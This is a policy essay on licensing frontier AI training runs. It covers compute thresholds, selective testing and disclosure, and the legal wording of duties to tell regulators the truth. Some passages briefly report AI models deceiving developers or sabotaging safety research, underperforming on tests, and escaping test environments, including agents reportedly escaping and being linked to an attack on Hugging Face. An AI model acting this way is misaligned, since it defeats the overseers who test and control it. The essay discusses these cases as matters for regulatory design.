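US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. The law on structuring, 31 U.S.C. 5324, makes it a crime to break up a transaction to evade that report, even if the money is legal. Prosecutors therefore have to prove purpose, usually from a pattern of deposits just under the limit. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court also required proof that the defendant knew structuring was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement the same year. That made the offence easier to prove, but shopkeepers who deposit small sums look much like people avoiding a report. After complaints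 that the Internal Revenue Service had seized the lawful earnings of small businesses, Congress in 2019 limited such seizures to money that came from an illegal source or was structured to conceal another crime.

US merger control also has a purpose rule. Companies must notify the government of large acquisitions and wait before completing them. The authorities disregard any device used for the purpose of avoiding this duty and look at the substance of the deal. The usual result is a filing and a civil penalty rather than prison. The authorities still need evidence of purpose, which they are most likely to find in the documents of the people who designed the deal. However, a buyer generally has to add together assets bought from the same seller within 180 days, whatever its reasons for dividing the purchase.

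Under the Clean Air Act, a factory needs a permit before making a change that raises its emissions by more than a set amount, so an operator might be tempted to split one expansion into several small ones. The Environmental Protection Agency counts projects together if they are "substantially related", technically or economically, and presumes that projects three or more years apart are not related in this way. The agency has to argue about engineering, but it doesn't have to prove that the operator meant to evade the rule. An honest operator whose two projects turn out to depend on each other may therefore need a permit it hadn't expected.

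Company X's divided run resembles the factory more than the bank deposits. Two deposits of $6,000 are connected only by the depositor's purpose, whereas the second part of a training run starts from the weights of the first, which can be proved from a log. If the licensing body had to prove purpose, it would need an internal message about staying under the threshold, and the company would say that it paused to test the model. Under a rule that adds the compute of both parts, the body needs only the two totals and proof that one set of weights led to the other.

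Adding up compute across runs would also cover a team that trained a model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations, had no plan to continue, and later changed its mind. It would be fair to require the team to apply for a licence before it crosses the threshold, without penalising it for the training already completed. The Clean Air Act's presumption that projects three or more years apart are separate would suit AI badly, because model weights keep their abilities however long they are stored.

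Purpose still matters for arrangements that adding up compute would miss, such as two companies with no formal tie privately agreeing to train one model together. A rule like the one in merger control would let the licensing body treat them as one developer. The heavier penalties should require proof that they meant to avoid the licence.

### Compute as a weakening measure

Counting training compute more accurately helps little if compute no longer predicts danger well. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warn in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that training compute has limited power to predict risk because it doesn't reflect how developers distribute models or how people use them. Algorithms also improve quickly, so a given amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Developers are using more compute on each answer after training, too. According to Pistillo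 and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can substitute for roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute.

They would correct for such methods by lowering the threshold. A model built by distillation, which they assume can reduce compute by up to nine-tenths, would face a limit of 10^25. For model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parts to a trained model, the limit would be 5 × 10^25, or 2 × 10^25 to be cautious. These figures are uncertain because reported reductions from expansion range from 20% to 76%, and they acknowledge that most of the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure reductions in compute. In a licensing system, each lower limit would also depend on the applicant's own description of how it built the model, which is another statement it could falsify.

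A licence required before training has to rely largely on compute, because little other evidence is available at that stage. Outsiders who monitor data centres may also be able to verify compute. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute should not be used alone, and may work best as a simple first filter to decide who needs closer attention. The threshold then needs to be adjusted up or down as methods improve. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions, while the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it, although more efficient training is a reason to lower it. The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact justify it.

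A filter also works badly if each developer decides for itself whether it is covered. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York rule on AI that left this decision to the regulated companies, many of which reported nothing. A licensing body could require a short compute notice from anyone planning a run above half the threshold. The notice would state the expected total, the weights the run starts from, and any plan to continue training. Company X would have to file one for its first part. If it left out the second part, the licensing body would have a false or incomplete statement to investigate, instead of no statement at all.

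## Selective testing and selective disclosure

The licensing body can check the statements in a compute notice or an application, but they can all be true and still mislead. Company X, for example, reported only the seventeen good results from its twenty biological-weapons tests. It could instead have skipped the tests it expected to go badly, or run all twenty on a version it had already trained to refuse requests about such weapons. The application would look much the same in each case, but in the last two an inspector would find no bad results in the company's files.

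### What silence tells a reviewer

Economists have studied selective disclosure mostly through sellers and buyers. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman who chooses to show a chart that may be accurate but favours one model by showing its lower lifetime cost. In separate 1981 papers, Milgrom and Sanford Grossman showed that a sceptical buyer can defeat this kind of selection, provided that the buyer knows the seller holds the information and the seller can prove it at no cost.

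Suppose a standard test gives each model a danger score, the percentage of attempts in which the model provides real help with a dangerous task. The possible scores are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, all equally common. A developer can withhold its model's score but can't fake it. The higher the reviewer believes the score to be, the stricter the safeguards it demands.

If nobody reported, the reviewer would assume the average, 50. Developers with 10 or 30 would then report their scores to get lighter safeguards. That leaves 50, 70 and 90 unreported, with an average of 70, so the developer with 50 reports as well. The average of the unreported scores rises to 80, and the developer with 70 reports. Only the developer with 90 has nothing to gain by reporting, so the reviewer can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

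*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985), the classic account, explains that unravelling can fail because the reader may not know whether the other side has any information. Suppose that of every ten developers, five never ran the test and have an average danger of 50, while the other five each have a different one of the five scores. If the developers with 70 and 90 stay silent alongside the untested ones, the reviewer will assume that each silent developer has the average danger of those seven, about 59. The developers with 70 and 90 therefore gain by staying silent, while the developer with 50 still does better by reporting.

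| Test result | Score the reviewer assumes if everyone has tested | Score the reviewer assumes if half have not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 70 | 59 (silent) |
| 90 | 90 | 59 (silent) |
| No test | – | 59 (silent) |

Even a little doubt about whether applicants have run a test protects the worst of them. If one developer in ten is untested, a developer that scored 70 will disclose its result, but one with the worst score, 90, will stay silent, and the reviewer will assume a score of about 76. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, Jung and Kwon's 1988 follow-up to Dye, describes how a silent manager may later disclose a result if outsiders learn of bad news on their own and fear something worse. The result shows that things are less bad than they feared, but it also proves that he had it all along. A licensing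 body should therefore ask when the applicant obtained any reassuring result it submits late.

### How compulsory disclosure can discourage testing

Requiring developers to report every result they have may discourage testing, because a developer that doesn't test has nothing to report. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) reached the paradoxical conclusion that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose".

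Suppose the test is free and the licensing body refuses any model whose assumed danger score is above 60. If disclosure is compulsory, the body believes that a developer reporting nothing hasn't tested, because the developer would have had to hand over any result. The body assumes a score of 50 and grants the licence. Testing would only expose the developer to a two-in-five chance of refusal, so it doesn't test. If disclosure is voluntary, a developer hiding a bad result could also claim not to have tested. The body knows that the test is free, so it treats silence as a bad result and refuses the licence. The developer then has to test and report, because that gives it a three-in-five chance of getting the licence.

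The same thing can happen when testing is expensive. Suppose each point of assumed danger costs a developer $1 million in extra safeguards. Under the voluntary rule in the table, an untested developer is assumed to score 59. A developer that tests can report a good score and hide a bad one, so it can expect an assumed score of about 41. The test is worth about $17 million to it, so if half of all developers can run the test for less than that, half will. Under a compulsory rule, the expected score is 50 with or without the test, so nobody pays for it.

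That example is extreme. In Polinsky and Shavell's model (*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, 2010), compulsory disclosure makes firms test less, but they still do some testing because they can use the results to adjust their prices to the risk. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure leads firms to find and publish more good news, which may outweigh their silence about bad news.

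This argument for voluntary disclosure is much weaker for a licence. Buyers gain from learning that a product is safer than they feared, but a licensing body mainly needs to see the 70s and 90s, which firms can keep hidden under the voluntary rule. Polinsky and Shavell also find that the choice of rule doesn't matter if firms must compensate every victim, but no developer could compensate every victim of an engineered epidemic. They note too that if a government could perfectly control how much firms test, it should make them disclose the results.

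Other economic papers reach different conclusions about how serious the problem is. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) found that compulsory disclosure is desirable for sellers, because they collect too much information when disclosure is voluntary, but that buyers might need to be allowed to stay silent. A licence applicant looks more like a seller. But *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that compulsory disclosure is no longer ideal when the owner of an asset is better informed even before investigating it, as an AI developer nearly always is. None of these models includes a regulator that can order tests.

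### Antidepressants in print and at the FDA

Drug trials provide the best evidence of how far selection can distort a record, because a company seeking approval for a drug has to report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including results that journals don't publish. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy (2008)* compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with the journal articles on the same trials.

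The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that, in the researchers' opinion, conveyed a positive outcome, and three were published as not positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA considered 51% of all the trials positive. The published trials also made the drugs look 32% more effective overall than the full data did.

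The researchers could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the articles or journals had turned them down. Either way, the distortion for readers was the same, and an applicant that passed on only what its staff had chosen to write up could mislead a licensing body just as badly. The FDA was not misled in this way because it had a list of the trials and could see which results were missing from the journals.

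Reporting has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the earlier study under the same title, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, using 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. They found that journals accurately reported 47% of negative trials, up from 11%, and that publication exaggerated the drugs' effect by about half as much as before. Between the approvals of the older and newer drugs, trial registration became a requirement (2005) and a US law made companies report results (2007).

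Those rules probably helped, but the newer trials were also about three times as large, and the sample is small, with seven of 15 negative trials reported accurately. Five negative trials of one drug, vilazodone, were never published, and the researchers list no registry number for any of them. That fits the idea that registered trials are harder to hide, though these five may have been too old for the rules to apply.

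### Choosing among versions of an AI model

AI developers can also choose which model to test. A developer usually finishes training with several variants, tuned differently, and can test them all before deciding which score to publish. Chatbot Arena is a website that scores models by having users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many variants privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

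The researchers could not see those private scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained. Instead, they submitted their own models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four models from other developers ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They disclosed this, and anyone allowed to submit two copies of a model could repeat the experiment.

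The gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error of about 20 points either way. But a company allowed to pick its best score benefits from that error. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above the model's true level.

A licence applicant would want the lowest score on a dangerous task. Suppose a model gives real help in 20% of attempts, and the developer runs a test of twenty attempts five times. If the developer reports only the lowest of the five results, it will report about 10% on average, even though every figure in the application would be genuine. A model may also underperform on a test without anyone at the company intending it.

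Published evaluations rarely contain enough detail for outsiders to detect selective testing or disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Companies tended to publish test results but said little about their methods, often too little for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A developer could exploit such an overlap by training a model to refuse exactly the questions on a safety test.

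The fall from 58 to 40 overstates the change in companies' behaviour, because Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators and collected the information themselves for six companies, which scored considerably lower than firms that prepared their own reports. The spread of scores is more informative, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. The index measures only what companies publish, and a developer may tell a regulator much more. Bommasani and colleagues list testing before release among the areas where information is lacking. They recommend legal protection for outside evaluators and whistleblowers, as well as disclosure by the companies.

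### Registration, fixed tests and full reporting

A licensing body could know which test results to expect, as the FDA does, if it required developers to register evaluations in advance. Before running a test in a listed field, such as biological weapons or hacking, the developer would file the test's name, the exact model version, the tools and the number of attempts. A missing result would then count against the developer as strongly as it does in the 1981 theory.

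But registration is easier to evade in AI than in medicine. A drug company would struggle to hide a trial with 400 patients, whereas one engineer can test a model overnight, look at the result and register only a repeat that is likely to go well. A register therefore needs access logs to check it against. Registration would also slow down researchers who run exploratory tests all day. Exempting those tests would help, but any developer could then call a bad result exploratory, so the application should still list exempt tests.

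A duty to run a fixed set of tests addresses the problem that Matthews and Postlewaite found, since a developer can no longer avoid a bad result by not testing. The rule should also specify which version of the model to test, for example the most capable one from before any refusal training, and require full scores. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) conclude in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test. On a test with a pass mark of 60, models with danger scores of 10 and 50 would get the same result.

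However, a fixed set of tests finds only the problems its designers thought of. Polinsky and Shavell mention that US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one, and don't require them to test the cables' durability. AI tests also go out of date much faster than bicycle tests, so the licensing body would have to revise its set at least yearly. Small applicants would find the more elaborate tests expensive to run.

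Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of variants tested privately, for example to three at a time. A limit makes sense on a leaderboard but would be perverse in licensing, because the licensing body wants more testing. The duty to report every score should still apply to licence applications. If Company X tests five variants, or one variant five times, its application should contain all five results.

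This duty discourages developers from running optional tests. The fixed set prevents that for the most important tests, and confidentiality would reduce the problem for the rest, because a bad result that only the reviewer sees harms the company less than a public one. Polinsky and Shavell's model also assumes that the state has some chance of finding out whether a firm holds a result. Without that chance, only honest developers would comply with a duty to report.

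Finally, the body could treat a missing result as the worst possible one. This is fair for a compulsory test, which every applicant can run, but harsh on a developer that hasn't run an optional one. In the earlier example, a model with an average danger of 50 would need safeguards designed for 90. The form could instead require either a result or the sentence "We have not run this test". An applicant that had a result would then have to lie to hide it, and the law usually punishes a lie more readily than silence.

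### Internal models and the reviewer's time

An applicant can also report on the wrong model. Developers use some of their most capable models internally, for example to write code for the next model, before or instead of releasing them. If Company X based its application only on its public models, it could leave out the best evidence of what the new run will produce.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of questions about internally deployed models, covering their capabilities, uses and safeguards, and the company's internal rules. The four priority questions are how the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones, which safeguards are in place, which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert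 reviews. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly. Regulators would get the details and the public would get a summary.

SB 53 already requires large developers to send California quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use, but it does not prescribe what the summaries must contain. For a licence, the most useful question is how the company's internal models differ from its public ones, because the answer shows whether the test results in the application come from the company's strongest model.

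Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would find such reports hard to verify, and that pressure to publish might discourage companies from examining their own practices too closely. They still think developers have little incentive to mislead, partly because the reports leave a written record that others can compare with later events. That seems optimistic for Company X, which has $500 million to gain and an 80% chance that nobody catches the misstatement. Their other example, in which the testing organisation METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI with the companies' permission, is more reassuring.

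Each of these duties adds to the documents the licensing body must read, and an applicant can hide a bad result among them. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* models a manager who must disclose a piece of news but may choose how complicated to make it, sometimes to reduce investors' understanding. If Company X had tested 50 versions of its earlier models on 20 tasks with ten sets of tools, it would have to give the licensing body 10,000 results. At ten minutes each, one reviewer would need about 42 working weeks to read them, while a 90-day review lasts about 13 weeks.

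Charnock and colleagues propose that a report's depth depend on how much the risk has grown since the last one, so that a company with little new to report could mostly refer to its earlier filing. A licensing body could do the same and also set the layout of applications. Each application would open with the worst result in each listed field, the model version and tools that produced it, and how many times the company ran the test. The other results would follow in a standard data format, so that the reviewer's software could search them for anything worse.

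## Wording the legal duty to tell the truth

An applicant that writes "We have not run this test" after running it breaks almost any honesty rule. Most misleading answers are less clear-cut, and the licensing body's power to act on them depends on a few words in the law, such as "material", "knowingly" and "complete". American courts have argued for decades over these words in cases about what companies tell investors and what nuclear reactor owners tell their regulator.

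For investors, the main provision is Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. In connection with the purchase or sale of securities, it prohibits untrue statements of material fact and omissions of material fact that make the company's other statements misleading. The nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.9, is shorter and stricter. It requires information that an applicant or licence holder gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to be "complete and accurate in all material respects".

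### Materiality

Neither rule covers trivial errors, such as a wrong postcode for a data centre. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about what shareholders should know before a vote, the US Supreme Court called a fact material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. The Court rejected a looser test, which covered anything a shareholder *might* consider important, because it feared that managers would respond with an "avalanche of trivial information".

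It is harder to judge whether an uncertain future event is material. The company in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, although it was. The Supreme Court decided that the importance of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its size. Suppose Company X's researchers see a 5% chance that the new model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. Under the *Basic* test, that chance would almost certainly be material because the harm would be so great. The person drafting the application might still leave it out as speculation, since the model will probably lack the ability.

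The NRC has used a lower bar than *TSC*, asking whether the information could influence a reasonable expert on its staff. That suits a licence better because the applicant decides what to leave out. If the duty covered only facts that *would* matter, Company X could withhold a bad test result after persuading itself that the reviewer would have approved the run anyway. The licensing body also should not have to show that the misstatement changed its decision. The European Commission fined Facebook even though it would have cleared the WhatsApp merger with the correct information.

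A lower threshold for materiality leads applicants to submit too much trivial information, which a fixed application format can only partly control. The law could also list facts that are always material, including total compute, the results of compulsory tests, models' past escapes from test environments, and internal forecasts. The percentage size of an error is a poor guide to whether it is material. If a licence is required above 10^26 operations, an applicant that declares 0.99 × 10^26 when the true figure is 1.01 × 10^26 is off by only 2%, but the difference determines whether it needs a licence.

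### State of mind

A law against false statements can cover only those the speaker knew were false, extend to reckless or careless ones, or apply regardless of fault. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that carelessness is not enough for a private suit under Rule 10b-5. Lower courts generally accept recklessness as well as intent.

Two years later a federal appeals court took the opposite approach in a nuclear power case, *Virginia Electric and Power v. NRC* (1978). The company had not told the regulator about a geological fault at its North Anna site. The Atomic Energy Act allows action against a licence holder for a "material false statement", and the judges ruled that an omission could be one, even if the company did not intend to deceive. The NRC adopted 10 CFR 50.9 in 1987, and a separate rule, 10 CFR 50.5, covers deliberate misconduct.

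Securities law and nuclear licensing differ for good reasons. Under Rule 10b-5, a company may owe damages to thousands of investors, and liability without fault would make it compensate them all for clerical errors. A reactor regulator mainly needs correct information, because a geological fault under a reactor is equally dangerous whether the owner hid it or forgot to report it. The AI licensing body is in a similar position, so any materially wrong statement of fact in an application should breach the duty. The applicant's state of mind can then determine the penalty.

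A rule that requires knowledge must also specify whose knowledge counts. Some US courts look only at what the person who made the statement knew, while others are more willing to consider what senior people at the company collectively knew. If only the author's knowledge counts, Company X has an incentive to have its application written by someone who never talks to the researchers. The law could avoid this by treating the applicant as knowing whatever the staff responsible for training and testing its models know.

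### Half-truths and silence

Macquarie Infrastructure didn't tell investors that a coming limit on sulphur in ships' fuel threatened its heavy fuel oil storage business. Investors sued after the share price fell. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a pure omission does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements, even when another regulation required the company to disclose the information. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

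A licensing rule modelled on 10b-5 would reward applicants for disclosing less. Company X would be liable if it reported only the seventeen biological-weapons tests that had good results, but not if it left out biological weapons entirely.

Section 11 of the Securities Act treats silence differently. It covers the registration statement that a company files before selling shares to the public, and it lets investors sue if the statement leaves out a fact that the rules required. A licensing law could likewise make applicants liable for omitting anything the application form requires, and the form could end with the question "Do you know of anything else that could affect a reasonable reviewer's decision?" An applicant that answered "no" while knowing of such a fact would be making a false statement.

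The nuclear rule needs no such device for the information an applicant provides, because that information has to be complete. For other information, 10 CFR 50.9 requires the applicant or licence holder to notify the NRC only of what it has identified as having significant implications for safety or security. A company that never works out what its data mean therefore has no duty to report them under this second requirement. This would be a serious gap in AI, because developers can easily leave worrying test results unanalysed.

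### Forecasts and opinions

A strict rule cannot require forecasts to be accurate, since an honest forecast of a test score may miss by ten points. US securities law protects many forecasts through a safe harbour, which Congress enacted in 1995 partly because it feared that lawsuits were discouraging companies from publishing them. In private suits, a company is not liable for a forecast if it labels the forecast as such and adds meaningful warnings about what could change the result, or if the investor cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. Because either condition is enough, some appeals courts protect even a knowingly false forecast that came with meaningful warnings.

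That would be far too lenient for a licence. Company X could write "moderate gains in coding", add a page on the unpredictability of AI, and avoid liability whatever its researchers believed. The knowledge condition would also protect an applicant that had never asked its researchers what they believed.

*Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) offers a better model. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful, and the government later sued over some of them. The Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about how it reached the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable reader would assume. Someone who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" will normally assume that the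 company didn't ignore contrary advice from its own lawyers.

Similarly, a reviewer who reads "we expect moderate gains in coding" will assume that Company X asked the people who build its models. If it didn't, or if they disagreed, the sentence misleads even if the person who signed it believed it. The Court did not require a company to disclose every fact that counts against its opinion, and a licensing body shouldn't either, since any large research team will include someone who expects a much stronger model. Disclosing the forecasts that the company used for its own decisions would be enough.

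### The duty to update

Securities law is weakest when circumstances change after a company makes a statement. A company that discovers a statement was false when made generally has to correct it. Courts disagree about whether it must also revise a forecast that was reasonable when made, and those that recognise such a duty keep it narrow. The 1995 safe harbour expressly imposes no duty to revise forecasts.

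A licence holder's declarations matter for as long as the run lasts, so the nuclear approach is again more useful. Under 10 CFR 50.9, a company that has identified significant safety information has two working days to notify the NRC. For AI, the law should replace "identified" with specific events: a decision to exceed the declared compute, a test score outside the forecast range, an escape from a test environment, or a new internal forecast that differs from the filed one. When Company X's team decides to continue from 1.3 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 operations, that decision would trigger the duty, and the body would hear about the extra training before it began.

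### The clauses in existing AI laws and bills

No AI law yet has an honesty clause for training applications, but several cover what developers publish or tell officials. *California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, a public database of AI laws, bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead about whether they follow their own published safety framework. The clause doesn't contain the word "knowingly", but it exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless statement is not exempt.

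New York legislators originally chose a weaker test. The version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025 barred large developers from *knowingly* making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the documents it required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, and the revised act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

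The FRONTIER Act, in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, also requires knowledge. A developer may not knowingly make an inaccurate statement, or convey a "false impression", about any subject that its report on a new model has to cover. The phrase "false impression" covers half-truths well, and the inaccuracy doesn't have to be material. But the clause applies only to the report a developer publishes when it deploys a model, so it leaves out the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. The bill has the same exemption as California's law for reasonable statements in good faith, which adds little because the offence already requires knowledge.

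Oddly, the bill is stricter about company details. A large developer must register its names, addresses and main owners, and it faces a daily penalty for false information, with no stated requirement that the developer knew it was false. Read literally, the bill would require the government to prove less to penalise a wrong office address than a wrong account of a model's hacking ability.

The EU AI Act comes closest to the nuclear rule. It lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. "Incomplete" covers omissions from the answer, but only if officials asked for the missing information.

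These laws also do little to make developers correct earlier statements. Under SB 53, a developer that learns more about a serious incident after reporting it "may" file an amended report. The FRONTIER Act would let developers amend their incident reports "as necessary" and would make them renew their registration after a material change, but it contains no general duty to correct a risk assessment.

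### One forecast under seven rules

If each of these rules were applied to Company X's understated forecast of "moderate gains in coding", the outcome would depend on who at the company knew the forecast was too low.

| Rule | Executives knew that the researchers expected more | Researchers expected more, but the drafters never asked | Everyone expected moderate gains after proper checks |
|---|---|---|---|
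| Rule 10b-5 | Liable, though good warnings might defeat a private suit | Not liable unless the failure to ask was reckless | Not liable |
| Section 11, after *Omnicare* | Liable | Probably liable | Not liable |
| 10 CFR 50.9 | Liable | Liable | Probably not liable if it supplied the evidence behind the forecast |
| SB 53 | Liable | Probably liable, since not asking was unreasonable | Exempt |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Liable | Depends on whose knowledge counts | Not liable |
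| FRONTIER Act, July text | Liable | Depends on whose knowledge counts | Exempt |
| EU AI Act | Liable if the forecast answered a formal request | Liable on the same condition, for negligence | Not liable |

Under the AI provisions, the company would be liable rather than the employee who wrote the sentence. The rules differ most in the middle column, which probably describes the most common case in a large firm.

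The table makes SB 53 look stronger than it is, because Company X would have two further defences under the real statute. The statute defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a forecast about an untrained model may fall outside the clause. It also limits catastrophic risk to single incidents involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so the company could argue that a sentence about coding was not a statement about any such risk. A licensing law should cover everything in the application, not only statements on a defined subject.

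### The Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, covers the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards for such models, meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without them.

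OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently over long periods, which it believed this model lacked. It admitted having no definitive test of that ability and relying on substitutes. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently, and that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

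OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, the safety report published with the model, contains some evidence against the company. The staff who ran simulated network attacks described results "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". Improved autonomy may still fall short of the level OpenAI had in mind, which the framework's wording apparently left open. The company's belief that it was following the framework is an opinion of the kind at issue in *Omnicare*, and under SB 53 the main issue would be whether that belief was reasonable. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

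September's complaint was about missing information. In May OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet legal requirements including SB 53. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company committed in that document to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6, first as a preview, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. It assessed both models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that this framework has no loss-of-control assessment.

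OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices fit legal requirements. That defence would be stronger if the newer document were only a commentary, but OpenAI has described it as applying relevant parts of the older approach to specific regulatory obligations.

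The clause on false statements would be hard to apply to the missing tiers, because OpenAI did not publish a false tier. The Midas Project has a better argument under other duties in SB 53, which require a large developer to follow its own framework and to summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. If OpenAI assigned tiers internally, it may have failed to report them, and if it assigned none, it may not have followed the framework. A licensing law therefore needs a list of what applications must contain as well as an honesty clause.

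### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November California sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July attack on Hugging Face. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the company had "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

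The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public by repeatedly saying that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. According to the complaint, the company broke its own policies, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI also told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are self-reported incidents, not confirmed cyberattacks.

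OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

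The state's choice of law makes sense. Under the Unfair Competition Law, prosecutors can challenge a business statement that is likely to deceive the public, even if they can't prove the company meant to. Using SB 53's clause would raise the question of whether the July attack, serious as it was, involved catastrophic risk at all. But a consumer law would do little against a false licence application, which consumers don't read and which may be confidential.

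The suit also shows how a company can frustrate an inquiry without telling a lie. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state. If the allegation is true, a ban on false statements would not have helped, but a rule like the EU's, which penalises incomplete answers, might have.

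### Whether honesty clauses teach firms to say nothing

These disputes support a common objection to honesty clauses, which is that they encourage developers to promise less. OpenAI exposed itself to the September complaint by promising risk tiers that the law didn't require. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 leaves companies to choose their own rules and only requires them to follow through. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the next developer to promise less. The February dispute supports the same objection, because an ambiguous promise gave OpenAI a defence that a clear one would not have.

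Silence is much less attractive to a licence applicant than to a company publishing a safety framework, because the licensing body can refuse to start its review until every answer is complete. On the earlier assumption that a 90-day delay would cost Company X about $500 million in sales, each day spent on a returned application would cost it about $5.6 million. Vague answers would still be attractive unless the form asks for figures, since "moderate gains in coding" is a complete answer to a loosely worded question.

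The wording of the duty can reduce the incentive further by protecting applicants who are specific and wrong. A clause that combines the better parts of the existing rules might read:

1. Every answer in an application must be complete and accurate in all material respects. A fact is material if it could affect a reasonable reviewer's decision.
2. A forecast meets this duty if the applicant believed it, made the inquiries that a competent developer would make, and disclosed every forecast that it used for its own decisions.
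3. A licence holder must correct an answer within two working days after any employee responsible for training or testing the model learns that it is wrong or out of date.

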